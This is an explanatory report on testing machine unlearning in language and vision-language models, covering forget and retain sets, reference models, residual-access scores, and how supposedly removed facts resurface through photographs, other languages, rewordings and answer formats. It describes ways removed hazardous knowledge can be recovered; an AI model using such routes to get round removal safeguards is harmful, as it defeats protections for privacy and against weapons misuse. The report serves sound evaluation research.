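# Checking That Knowledge Removed from an AI Model Cannot Return Through Another Input Route

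## How knowledge is removed from a model and what an input route is

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had never learned specific material, such as a person's private details or the text of a novel. Developers usually check the result by typing direct questions in English. But a model can receive the same request in many other forms, and training that works on one form may have little effect on the others.

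*Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using models that accept both pictures and text. The researchers trained the models, on written passages alone, to stop giving the singer Taylor Swift's birthplace. The versions in which training could adjust every weight (the numbers that make up the model) then answered a typed question about her birthplace with replies such as "I do not know." The researchers next showed these models a photograph of her and asked where the person in it was born. Those trained with direct preference optimisation or negative preference optimisation answered "West Reading", the town the researchers had tried to remove, while a model trained to refuse still said it did not know. When the researchers trained on photograph and text together instead, none of these fully adjusted versions named the town on either test.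 This is one fact about one person, chosen as an illustration, but the results of the paper's benchmark, UNLINK-VL, over 250 people, places and works point the same way.

### Why developers remove knowledge and seldom retrain

Privacy law creates some of the demand for removing knowledge from models. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to have their data deleted, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, note that language models can output memorised details such as social security numbers. Models can also reproduce text from copyrighted books, and Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, list the lawsuits against OpenAI and Meta among the pressures on developers.

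Another reason to remove knowledge is that it could help someone build a weapon. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry as a proxy for such knowledge. They argue for unlearning because users can often get around a model's trained refusals but cannot extract knowledge the model does not have. They accept that unlearning also makes the model less useful to defenders, who use much of the same knowledge, and suggest offering the unaltered model to vetted specialists.

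The clean way to meet any of these demands is to delete the material from the training data and train again from scratch. Developers rarely do this because training a large model is expensive. Finding the material is also hard, because training data run to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the people doing the unlearning may not have the data at all. Liu and colleagues, for example, did not have it. So in practice, developers train the finished model a little further.

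### The forget set, the retain set and two models to compare

Retraining is still the standard for judging removal. Yoon and colleagues write D for the full training data and F for the *forget set*, the part to remove. The rest, D minus F, is the *retain set*. Training on D produces the *original model*, and training in the same way on only the retain set produces the *reference model*.

Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. The formal definition therefore compares probability distributions over models. Unlearning is exact if its results follow the same distribution as the reference models, and approximate if a stated distance between the two distributions stays below a tolerance τ. Yoon and colleagues allow that distance to be measured on either the weights or the behaviour on a chosen set of prompts. Measuring behaviour is the practical option,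 but an unlearned model can closely match the reference on English questions and still differ greatly from it on Hindi ones.

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, built the standard small-scale version of this set-up. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 200 fictitious authors, so no earlier training data can contain facts about them. Each author has 20 questions and answers, and the prompts included random birthplaces, genres and parents' occupations to keep the biographies varied. The researchers briefly trained an existing language model on all 4,000 question-answer pairs to get the original model. They trained another copy on the retain set alone to get the reference model, which takes little compute at this scale. TOFU provides forget sets of 1%, 5% and 10%. The smallest covers 2 authors and 40 questions (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*), and the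 largest covers 20 authors and 400 questions.

TOFU's main score is based on a *truth ratio* for each question in the forget set: the average probability the model assigns to several wrong answers, divided by the probability it assigns to a reworded correct answer, with both adjusted for length. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with the distribution in the reference model. A high p-value means the test found no significant difference between the two. None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues first tried reached a p-value above 0.05 on the 1% split.

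*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) still uses the TOFU benchmark, taking models trained only on the retain set as its approximation of ideal unlearning. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) question how far TOFU results carry over to real knowledge, because a model may represent invented facts learned in brief extra training differently from real facts learned during its main training.

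Terminology varies across the original papers. Zhang and colleagues use "reference model" for the original model, the reverse of the usage here. Other papers call what this report calls the reference model a "retain model" or an "oracle".

### Four ways of training a model to forget

*Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training. A language model learns by adjusting its weights to make the next token of its training text more probable, and *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) proposes flipping the sign of that objective on the text to be removed. This text, called the forget set, consists of running passages in some studies and question-answer pairs in TOFU. Zhang and colleagues found that the method tends to soon reduce the model's output to gibberish, because the weight updates stay just as strong after the text has become improbable.

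*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, uses the same material but takes smaller steps as the passages become less probable. Its loss depends on r, the probability the model now gives a passage divided by the probability the original model gave it. The loss is the average over the forget set of (2/β) · log(1 + r^β), where β is a setting the developer chooses. Each step is therefore a gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). This factor is 1 at the start, when r = 1. With β at 1, it falls to about 0.18 when the passage is a tenth as probable as before, and continues towards zero as r falls further. As β approaches zero, the factor approaches 1 for every r, and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

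*Representation misdirection* (RMU) changes the model's internal activity directly, and its output probabilities change as a result. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) describes training that pushes the activity produced by forget-set text towards a fixed random vector, while a second term keeps the activity for retain-set text close to its original values. The training text usually consists of documents on a topic. For an early version of the method, Li and colleagues used biology papers and text from GitHub as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. One of their models' scores fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biosecurity questions, where guessing gives 25%, and by only 1.5 points on a general knowledge test.

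In *refusal training*, the developer pairs each question about the target with an answer like "I don't know" and trains the model on those pairs in the ordinary way. Maini and colleagues used a hundred variants of the phrase and also trained on retain-set questions with their true answers. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a related method, trains the model to favour one answer over another. The preferred answer may be a refusal or, as in the Taylor Swift case, a false statement ranked above the true one.

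Some products sold or studied as unlearning only filter the model's output or add special instructions to the prompt. They don't change the weights, so the model still contains the knowledge.

### What counts as a route

A *route* is one way of putting the same request to a model. Its modality (text, picture or sound), language, script, format and wording all help to fix it, and so does the language in which the answer must come. Typed English was the *source route* in the Taylor Swift case, because the researchers used it in the unlearning. The photograph was a *held-out route*, one they kept for testing. The main kinds are these:

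- **Wording and format.** The request can be a paraphrase, a sentence with a gap to fill, a multiple-choice item or a piece of code that needs the fact to run. It can also be indirect, such as a question about which state a singer's birthplace lies in.
- **Language and script.** Hindi in its own script and Hindi in Latin letters are separate routes, and a question in Hindi with an answer in English is another again.
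- **Pictures and speech.** A photograph can take the place of a name, or a recording the place of typed text.
- **Inputs to image generators.** Unlearning goes by the name *concept erasure* here, and a request may arrive as a reference picture, as a learned embedding (a list of numbers fed in where words would go) or through the random noise from which the picture starts.

The number of possible input routes grows quickly. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) covers 174 language-script pairs and uses each for both questions and answers. This gives a grid of 30,276 question-answer combinations, not counting rewordings of the question. The benchmark samples only five strips of that grid.

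Lizzo and Heck's term "access path" is broader than "route" because it also covers recovery procedures, such as training the model further until the fact comes back. It helps to keep these procedures separate from routes because they require more than sending the model an input.

### Removal and suppression

A model may stop giving a fact because training has changed the weights that let it produce the fact, or only how it responds to certain requests. The two look identical on the source route. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, puts most gradient-based methods in the second group, which it calls behavioural suppression. It says these methods remove the output under standard prompts, but the knowledge may remain in the weights.

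Yoon and colleagues argue that most methods called "unlearning" should not be called that. They classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppressing outputs, RMU as scrambling internal representations, and refusal training as setting a policy about when to abstain. None of these guarantees a match with the reference model. Their criticism of scoring seems right even if one rejects their terminology. If the only measure is how rarely the correct answer appears, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. A reference model would score lower, because a model never trained on text about an invented novelist will still sometimes guess the novelist's genre correctly.

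There is direct evidence that a model can still contain knowledge that no longer appears in its answers. Jang and Lee (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, applied 12 unlearning methods to image classifiers, located the internal features tied to the removed class, and steered those features while the model ran. For most methods, this recovered a large share of the removed information. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) examines facts that a language model lost by accident while learning later ones. Some of these facts had been taught by repeating a statement. When the model could no longer correctly answer any test question about such a fact, the statement still kept about 69% of the log-probability gain from its original training.

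Li and colleagues, however, found some evidence that unlearning does remove knowledge. After they applied an early version of RMU, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity could pick the right answer to the hazardous questions only slightly more often than chance. But such a classifier detects only knowledge that is easy to read from that activity, and Atil and colleagues cite later studies in which brief further training often brought unlearned knowledge back.

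Suppression can be enough when a company only wants its chatbot to avoid a subject, but it is a weak basis for a privacy claim. In the Taylor Swift case, the refusal-trained model passed the photograph test even though no part of its training was designed to remove the fact, so a single refusal is little evidence that a fact has been removed.

### Why training on one form leaves others working

Part of the explanation is what the training objective measures. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, give the example of the novelist Stephen King's birth year. A model trained on question-answer pairs may stop answering "When was Stephen King born?" but still fill in the year when it is left blank in a sentence. In their experiments, the refusal became tied to the form of the question, so refusal training cut the probability of the correct answer by 58% on plain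 questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank items and 5% on multiple choice.

Gradient ascent and NPO have a related weakness. They make particular tokens, such as "1947", improbable, but the correct reply to a multiple-choice question is a letter such as "A", which the training did not make less likely. The same dependence on exact tokens appears across languages. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) cites an earlier finding that when a technique for editing single facts changed facts about "cheese", the changes did not carry over to "fromage".

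The photograph may work in a similar way. A passage about Taylor Swift trains the model on what follows her name, and the question about the photograph does not contain her name. This is a guess that the case does not test.

The other part of the explanation is how models store facts. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested whether a model stores a fact in one place and uses it for every kind of question. They first tracked 230 simple facts, such as capitals and official languages, while a 7-billion-parameter model was being trained. If the model used the same stored fact for every question format, then once it could produce the fact in one format, it should also produce it in any other format it had already mastered. In 47.9% of the cases they could test, it did not do so when expected.

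The researchers then searched several trained models for small groups of components that mattered to one fact in one format. In a representative case, switching off one group cut accuracy on that fact and format by 29% to 89%, while accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. They designed the search to favor groups with this property, so the result shows that separable groups exist, but not how often an unlearning method hits only one of them. The separation was also incomplete, and the multiple-choice and true-or-false formats overlapped more with the others. The researchers did no unlearning themselves, but they infer that unlearning aimed at one format may leave the fact intact in others.

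Knowledge in multilingual models seems to be partly shared across languages. Lizzo and Heck report that facts in these models depend on a shared component and a smaller component specific to each language. Removing the shared component caused forgetting in every language they examined, while removing one language's component mainly affected that language. Whether unlearning only in English also removes the knowledge in Hindi would then depend on which component it changes.

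Elhelo and colleagues found that a model can also partly get around the removal without a change of format, by writing out its reasoning before it answers. They switched off the components for a format and tested one model on questions about which country a landmark is in. The model lost 20% to 72% of its accuracy when it had to answer at once, but 12% to 30% when it could write out its reasoning first, apparently because the reasoning drew on components that serve other formats.

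## Setting up the test: the claim, the comparison models and the matched questions

To test a removal across several routes, the tester first writes down the claim to be tested. The tester then chooses comparison models, writes questions that cover the same facts on every route, and checks that the original model could answer them. Errors at this stage often make the unlearning look more effective than it was. For example, if a question is badly translated, the unlearned model will fail to answer it and appear to have forgotten the fact.

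### Writing the claim

Lizzo and Heck distinguish two claims. *Behavioural forgetting* means that a model appears to have forgotten the information when asked a particular set of test questions. *Information inaccessibility* means that nobody can recover the information by any method in a stated family, such as translating the question or training the model further. Tests can show behavioural forgetting directly, but they can only add evidence for inaccessibility, because a finite set of questions always leaves others untried.

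Lizzo and Heck propose three levels of test. In-distribution forgetting, the easiest to pass, uses the forget-set questions as the benchmark supplies them, and they describe this as the current default. Access-path generalisation changes the form of the questions but keeps their meaning, through paraphrases, translations, other scripts or pictures. Adversarial recoverability covers deliberate attempts to get the information back, such as specially written prompts, extraction attacks and further training. They cite earlier work in which such attacks succeeded on models that had passed the other two levels.

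They also consider the objection that a fixed benchmark is good enough when broader testing would take too many resources. They reply that the benchmark then supports only the narrower claim of success on that benchmark. This seems right, and a small team can still run only the benchmark if it states the narrower claim. Their own evidence comes from changes of language and script, mostly with one unlearning method and invented facts. That is enough to refute a general claim that information has gone, but it gives little indication of how often other methods would fail.

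The claim should define its target as a list of facts that someone can turn into questions. Yoon and colleagues point out that a request to "forget Stephen King" could cover his biography, his books, quotations from them or writing about their film adaptations. Entailed statements also make the target ambiguous. If the target is that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether the model may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital.

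The claim should also specify whether the model may still give a fact that appears in both the forget set and the retain set. A model retrained without the forget set could still learn that fact from the retain set, so a correctly unlearned model could also give it. This answer is acceptable if the claim is that the influence of certain data has been removed, but it is a failure if the claim is that the model will never disclose the fact.

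The *access level*, or what a user can do to the model, comes next. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, a tester can send queries and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access also lets the tester see some of the internals, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens, and train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives a full view of the internals.

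These labels are too coarse for a claim about unlearning. Reading token probabilities and training the model further both count as grey-box access, but only the training could bring lost knowledge back, so it is safer to list the permitted operations. The tester may also have more access than the users in the claim. Token probabilities give more accurate estimates than repeated sampling, so they are useful even when the claim concerns people who can only send queries. But a test limited to queries cannot support a claim about a model whose weights anyone can download.

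A complete claim might read: "Users who can only send queries get these 400 facts from the unlearned model no more often than from a model trained without them, whether they ask in English, in Hindi in either script, or with a photograph." This wording makes it clear that the claim does not cover speech, Chinese or further training.

### Measuring against the original and reference models

A score for the unlearned model alone is hard to interpret. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* places it on a scale between the original model and the reference model. The result is the *residual access*, R:

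R = (unlearned − reference) / (original − reference)

Each term is a model's mean score on one route. For the score, the researchers use the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for length. A tester who sees only outputs could use the share of correct answers instead.

Suppose the original model scores 0.85 on a route, the reference model 0.10 and the unlearned model 0.25. The original scores 0.75 above the reference, and the unlearned model still scores 0.15 above it. R is therefore 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20, so a fifth of the original access remains. R is 0 if the unlearned model scores the same as the reference and 1 if it scores the same as the original.

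The reference score can be well above zero. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on the 10% split of TOFU, scored by word overlap with the correct answer. The original model scored 93.16 out of 100 and a retrained model scored 39.11. The retrained model could presumably reuse words from the question and guess some answers.

Scores can also fall below the reference. On the same split, gradient ascent reduced the overlap to 24.18, which gives an R of −0.28. But overlap on the retain set also fell, from 92.22 to 10.23, so the method had damaged the model's answers in general. The aim is an R close to zero, and a negative R is a warning sign.

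R is calculated from averages, which can hide very different outcomes. In the worked example, the average of 0.25 could mean that every fact kept a fifth of its gap, or that four facts in five dropped to the reference level of 0.10 while the rest stayed at 0.85. The second case is much worse for a privacy claim, so the tester should keep the score for each fact.

A reference model's results vary somewhat from one training run to the next. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught invented facts to small open models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. They then trained the reference model several times and compared the copies' loss in nats, where one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability. In a typical model family, the loss on one fact in ten differed between copies by more than 0.93 nats, or a factor of 2.5 in probability. In the noisiest family,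 the figure was 2.92 nats. Testers with enough resources should train several reference models and give little weight to differences smaller than the spread between them.

Testing a *control model*, which is known not to hold the target, shows whether the test itself supplies the answer. This check matters most for image generators.

### When no reference model exists

Outside benchmarks, evaluators often have no reference model to compare with. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) considers companies that fine-tune an open model on private data and later have to remove part of that data. Even there, the evaluator typically cannot access a model retrained without that part.

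Yoon and colleagues recommend using the strongest available substitute and stating what it does and does not approximate. They suggest:

- repeating only the training stage that introduced the forget set, when the material came in during fine-tuning
- retraining a smaller model with and without the material
- using the last saved copy of the model from before the material came in

A developer who still has the fine-tuning data can often repeat fine-tuning without the forget set, which gives the closest match. Using an older copy of the model takes less compute, but that copy lacks everything else the model has learned since, so differences between the two may have nothing to do with the forget set. If no comparison model is available, Yoon and colleagues say the developer should claim only that the model did not disclose the knowledge under the tested prompts.

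Some studies of real-world knowledge, such as that of Liu and colleagues, report the fall in accuracy as a share of the original model's accuracy, which is equivalent to setting the reference to zero. In the worked example, residual access would then be 0.25 / 0.85 = 0.29 instead of 0.20, because lucky guesses would count as retained knowledge.

Yang and Yeung tried another approach, which compares the forgotten facts with similar facts that the model never learned. It works as follows:

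1. Write new facts of the same type as the forgotten ones, and keep them out of all training.
2. For every fact in both groups, measure the unlearned model's loss on wordings that no training used. Subtract the loss of the base model, from before it learned any of the facts.
3. Rank all the differences. If the forgotten facts have significantly lower values than the never-learned ones, the model still holds some of the knowledge.

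Subtracting the base model's loss accounts for some facts being easier to guess than others. Because the unlearned model is used to score both groups, general damage raises the loss on both and is not mistaken for forgetting.

The test needs enough never-learned facts to be able to reject a model. With m forgotten facts and n never-learned ones, the smallest p-value it can produce is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose m items from m + n. With four of each there are 70 ways, so the smallest p-value is about 0.014. That is low enough to reject a single model at the usual 0.05 level, but Yang and Yeung tested up to 20 unlearned models together, and correcting for this required a p-value of 1/400. With four never-learned facts, their test could not reject any of the 820 models, however much knowledge remained. With 16, the smallest possible p-value fell to 1/4,845, and the test rejected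 498 of them. Extra never-learned facts take little compute, since they only have to go through the model once.

To check the test, Yang and Yeung ran it on models for which they knew the correct result, in 45 combinations of model and random seed. It rejected the original model in all 45 and accepted the reference in 44. Passing is still weak evidence of removal. Of the 322 unlearned models that passed, only 28% were equivalent to the never-learned state within retraining noise. Yang and Yeung also built a model that kept all its knowledge but had a fixed penalty on the tokens of the answers it was supposed to forget. It passed in 28 of the 45 combinations, because the test checks only for too little forgetting.

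The approach also fails for facts that a model can guess. On TOFU, the real reference model had a loss of roughly 0.5 to 2 on the forgotten answers, while the loss on never-learned questions was about 8. No sensible amount of unlearning could raise the loss to 8, so the test rejected every candidate. The approach suits arbitrary facts, such as an identity number, much better than guessable ones, such as a novelist's genre.

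### Comparing methods at equal forgetting

A developer comparing unlearning methods can mistake differences in training strength for differences in how well forgetting carries over to other routes. Suppose method A leaves a residual access of 0.40 on Hindi questions and method B leaves 0.55. If A had closed 99% of the gap in English and B only 75%, B might do as well as A after more training. The stopping point can vary widely even for a single method. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, gradient ascent left an R of 0.23 on the 1% split of TOFU and −0.28 on the 10% split.

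*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* handles this with *matched stopping*. The researchers saved copies of the model at short intervals during unlearning and measured how much of the gap between the original and reference scores each copy had closed on the source routes. They kept the first copy that had closed at least 95% of the gap on average across the source languages and at least 90% in each one. With an original score of 0.85 and a reference score of 0.10, closing 95% of the gap means reaching 0.1375. The unlearned model in the worked example scores 0.25, so it has closed only 80% and would need more training before the comparison.

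Without this rule, a method can look effective on held-out routes because it has reduced the model's output to gibberish, or seem to protect the retain set because it has not yet removed much knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* notes that the lack of a common evaluation standard makes published results hard to compare, and the choice of stopping point adds to the difficulty. For example, Liu and colleagues ran every method for three passes over the data, regardless of how much knowledge each had removed by then.

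Matched stopping has limits. The 95% is an average, so one fact in twenty could remain fully intact on the source route. The rule is also meant for comparing methods, so a developer deciding whether to release a particular model should test that model as it stands.

### Writing matched questions

*Matched questions* ask for the same fact through different routes and have the same correct answer. The easiest way to write them is to start from a triple of subject, relation and answer. Liu and colleagues wrote a typed question and a photograph question about Taylor Swift from the triple (Taylor Swift, place of birth, West Reading), changing only how the question identifies her.

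The researchers took the facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had GPT-4o turn each fact into a clear question with a short answer. Automatic checks removed malformed, duplicate and ambiguous items. Human reviewers then corrected errors in the questions and confirmed that each image showed the right subject. The final forget set has 11,906 questions, each in a typed and a picture version.

Matched questions can easily differ in more than the input route. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses some questions that show a picture and also give the name, such as "Given that this is Anika Sharma-Nguyen, what is their address?" A model can answer this without recognising the face, so only the version that leaves out the name tests whether the picture works as a route. A question in Hindi that needs a Hindi answer changes both the input and output languages,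 so a tester should also ask it in Hindi with the answer still in English.

The test must not reuse the material used for unlearning. Liu and colleagues collected two photographs of each subject and used one for unlearning and the other for testing. If both steps used the same photograph, a model could pass by learning to respond differently to that image. The test questions also need wordings that were not used in training. Yang and Yeung studied unlearned models that seemed adequate because they closely matched the reference on the training wordings. On new wordings, these models' loss on the forgotten facts was on average 2.82 nats lower than on facts they had never learned, which makes the correct answer about 17 times as probable. Yang and Yeung also kept one set of wordings sealed and used it only once, to check their finished test. Anyone who expects to repair a model and test it again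 should also set some questions aside.

The main extra work in testing across languages is translation. In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 3,800 questions about 200 invented people in each of ten languages. They gave a language model only one person's name and one attribute at a time, so that each question would cover a single fact. They then machine-translated the English questions, translated the results back into English and had a language model compare the meanings. If the meanings differed, they revised the translation and repeated these steps until a human reviewer accepted the back-translation.

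They left personal names in Latin letters in every version, because a model cannot determine how an invented name should be written in another script. This keeps the subject the same, but the test would miss a model that responds only when the name is in Tamil script.

Checking a back-translation is easier than finding a fluent reader for each language, but it can miss errors. Hwang and colleagues used the same translation service in both directions, so if the service mistranslated a phrase and then reversed the mistake, the check might not catch it. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* used one system to translate and another to translate back. It also used an automatic quality score and counted the questions for which back-translation failed. Languages that did unusually badly on two or more measures could not be used for training, which ruled out Chokwe, Dyula, Fon and Tosk Albanian.

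Lizzo and Heck report a more direct check. Fluent bilingual reviewers read 400 examples in each language or script and judged whether the facts, the author's identity and the correct answer had survived. The pass rate ranged from 93.25% for Chinese in Latin letters to 99.25% for Italian. Even the lowest rate seems good enough for comparing averages, since the original and reference models answer the same faulty questions. It is less adequate for claims about individual facts, because about one question in fifteen may not have asked what the tester intended.

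### Checking that each route was open

A route can look secure after unlearning because the model could never use it. If the original model does not understand spoken Swahili, the unlearned model's failure to answer spoken Swahili questions does not show whether the unlearning worked. The invented scores below illustrate this problem.

| Route | Original | Reference | Unlearned | Residual access | What it means |
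|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed English | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.04 | Nearly all access removed |
| Photograph | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.60 | Most access remains |
| Spoken Swahili | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 | Not testable |

Swahili has the lowest unlearned score and a perfect residual access of 0. But the original model scored only 0.01 above the reference, so unlearning had almost nothing to remove. Such a small gap also makes the ratio unstable. If the unlearned score had been 0.09, residual access would have been 1.

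*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* counts a route as open only if the original model gives the correct answers a mean probability of at least 0.10 and at least 0.05 above the reference. The researchers also counted how often teaching a model facts in one language opened routes with both the question and the answer in another. For this count, they measured the 0.05 gain against the same model before it learned the facts. On average, 53.5% of these routes qualified, but only 29.6% did for the Llama model. Without this check, a tester could have counted the routes that never opened as successful removals.

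The cut-offs are a judgement. If a route only just qualifies, with scores of 0.10 and 0.05, the gap is so small that a change of 0.01 moves residual access by 0.20. A larger minimum gives steadier numbers but leaves fewer routes to test.

The check applies to individual facts as well. Before building their test, Liu and colleagues kept only the subjects that two model families could each recognise both by name and by picture. Before unlearning, one of the models they then tested correctly answered 85.1% of the typed forget-set questions and 82.6% of the picture questions, so it could clearly use the knowledge through both routes, and to a similar degree. But the original model failed on about one question in six, and a tester who counts facts should set those questions aside.

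Kwon and colleagues found that some published benchmarks, which work like TOFU but add pictures of the invented people, do not meet this condition. They repeated the first stage, in which a model memorises personal details, with two of these benchmarks, FIUBench and MLLMU-Bench, and found that the models had learned few of the details. They call this a *stage 1 failure* and argue that it makes any later unlearning result unreliable.

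The researchers looked for signs of memory inside the models as well as in their answers. For comparison, they used 20 public figures whom the base model could already identify. They gave each model the opening words "The name of the person in the image is" and measured the probability it assigned to the correct name. This probability was high for the public figures and low for the people in the two benchmarks. To find where the answer came from, they also replaced part of the question with something irrelevant and restored the model's internal activity layer by layer. Restoring particular layers brought the answer back for a public figure, but they found no clear pattern for an invented person from FIUBench.

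Part of the cause was too little training data. FIUBench has one image and 20 questions for each person. When Kwon and colleagues trained models on between 20 and 200 questions about one person, recall improved with the number of questions, although signs of overfitting appeared at 180. The mix of questions also mattered. Existing benchmarks almost always ask about "the person in the image" without giving a name, so the model has to learn the face and the fact together. Recall was best, both with and without the name in the question, when 70% of the training questions gave the name.

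The researchers used these findings to build a benchmark, ReMem, with 20 invented people and 100 questions about each. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on it gave the exact personal detail for 91.50% of the questions, and for 81.33% when both the wording and the images were new. The same model scored 13.33% before this training, so some details can be guessed, and even perfect removal would not bring the score to zero.

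With the route open, the results after unlearning are easier to interpret. Negative preference optimisation, the most effective of the five methods at forgetting, reduced exact answers about the removed people to 21.79% on questions that gave the name. The figure was 32.14% on new wordings and images. A model that had never learned the details could have scored near 13% on both without any unlearning.

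Some results on the older benchmarks may still be reliable, since a tester could keep only the facts that the original model answers correctly. If the model learned very few, though, little would be left to test. When a model is trained on invented facts, the researcher can fix this by teaching the facts better. With real knowledge, the tester can only measure which routes are open and list the closed ones as untested. A closed route may open later, for instance if someone trains the model to understand Swahili speech.

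## Testing rewordings, code formats and indirect questions

A typed English question can change in several ways and still depend on the same fact. The smallest change is to reword it. Larger changes affect the form of the answer or the text around the question, or turn the request into code. The largest is to ask about something else that the model can work out using the fact. Testing in roughly this order makes sense because, if a light rewording brings a fact back, harder tests of that fact add little.

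### Rewording the question

To cover rewordings systematically, *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* takes 25 types of paraphrase from an existing linguistic classification. One type leaves the question unchanged and serves as a control. The other 24 fall into six groups:

- changes to word forms, such as a different tense or a different modal verb ("could", "might")
- changes of vocabulary, such as a synonym, another spelling or another name for the same thing
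- changes of vocabulary that also alter the structure, such as using an opposite
- changes of sentence structure, such as active to passive or moving a detail into a subordinate clause
- changes of discourse, such as turning a question into a command
- other changes, such as a new word order or an added detail

GPT-5.4 paraphrased the TOFU questions. Many types of paraphrase do not suit a given question, so the set contains 52,916 paraphrases, about 13 per question.

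The researchers then ranked the types after unlearning with SimNPO, a simplified form of negative preference optimisation (NPO). They compared two types at a time, using the questions that existed in both versions. The winner on each question was the version for which the model gave the correct answer a higher probability. Only nine types shared enough questions for a full ranking. Modal-verb wordings won 67.6% of their comparisons and came first in all three model families. Wordings with a rearranged subordinate clause won 58.8%, and those that changed the sentence form, for example from question to command, won 58.1%.

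Modal-verb wordings had also led before unlearning, with 77.7%, so their first place partly reflects how well the original model answered them. The changes in win rate are more informative. The two kinds of synonym swap lost about 5 and 7 points, while passive voice, word order, subordinate clauses, sentence form and reorganised sentences each gained 4 to 7 points. This pattern would fit a method that suppresses wordings close to the training questions more than rearranged ones. But each pair of types shared only 12 to 92 questions, and the ranking covers one unlearning method. A win rate also does not measure how much access remains, since one wording can beat another when both score near zero. A tester should calculate residual access for each type instead.

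*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives stronger evidence that rewording matters. After unlearning, models made many errors on the questions used in the unlearning but far fewer on a separate set that worded the same claims differently.

### Changing the form of the answer

Ye and colleagues tested how far the unlearning of 200 well-known people carries over between answer formats. They used plain, fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice questions, as well as questions the model had to answer one character at a time. A model usually produces a familiar word as one or two tokens, but spelling it out requires other tokens, which the unlearning never made less probable.

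The table gives their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each cell shows the percentage fall in the probability of the correct answer, first on the forget set and then on the retain set.

| Method | Plain question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42 / 8 | 49 / 21 | 20 / 8 | 15 / 4 |
| NPO | 47 / 6 | 53 / 21 | 20 / 7 | 17 / 5 |
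| Refusal training | 58 / 48 | 34 / 29 | 6 / 5 | 19 / 14 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 49 / 33 | 27 / 20 | 4 / 1 | 12 / 6 |

Gradient ascent and NPO achieved about half of the intended removal when the model gave the answer in its usual form, and much less when it gave the answer as a letter or character by character. Refusal training greatly lowered scores on plain questions about the targets, but scores on the retain set also fell by 48% in the same format, so the model had mostly learned to refuse such questions about anyone.

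The multiple-choice results are a little better than they look. If each item had four options, a model with no knowledge would still give the right letter a probability of about 25%. The original model averaged 71%, so complete removal would have cut this by only about 65%. Gradient ascent reduced it to 57%, which is 31% of the way to chance. That is still well short of the 49% fall on fill-in-the-blank items, which tested the same facts.

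The retain set also shows when a method that seems to have removed knowledge has only damaged the model. On a Mistral model, NPO cut the probability of spelled-out answers by 80% on the forget set, but also by 72% on the retain set.

Some formats test more than knowledge. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* includes items that pair an assertion with a reason and ask the model to judge whether each is true and whether the reason explains the assertion. Error rates on these items were high after unlearning, but they overstate forgetting because the models often judged both statements correctly and failed only on the link between them. Unlearning also harmed retain-set performance on this format more than on most others.

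A multiple-choice score can be low just because the model does not reply with a letter. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, checked for this by scoring each item in two ways. *Output accuracy* uses the token the model produces. *Logit accuracy* uses whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest internal score (logit). If a model retained the answer but did not output it, its output accuracy would be low and its logit accuracy high.

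They ran the check on the WMDP biosecurity questions. The original model, Zephyr-7B, answered 66.5% correctly. After representation misdirection (RMU), only 40% of the replies were valid answer letters, and about 40% of those were correct. After another method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), 90% were valid. When the researchers scored invalid replies at 25%, the rate expected from guessing, the RMU and ELM models both scored about 30%.

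Output and logit accuracy agreed closely across the tested methods. This suggests that refusals and odd formatting were not masking correct answers. The RMU model's 40% accuracy on valid replies is above chance, but it is weak evidence of surviving knowledge, because the model may have given a valid letter mostly on the easier questions.

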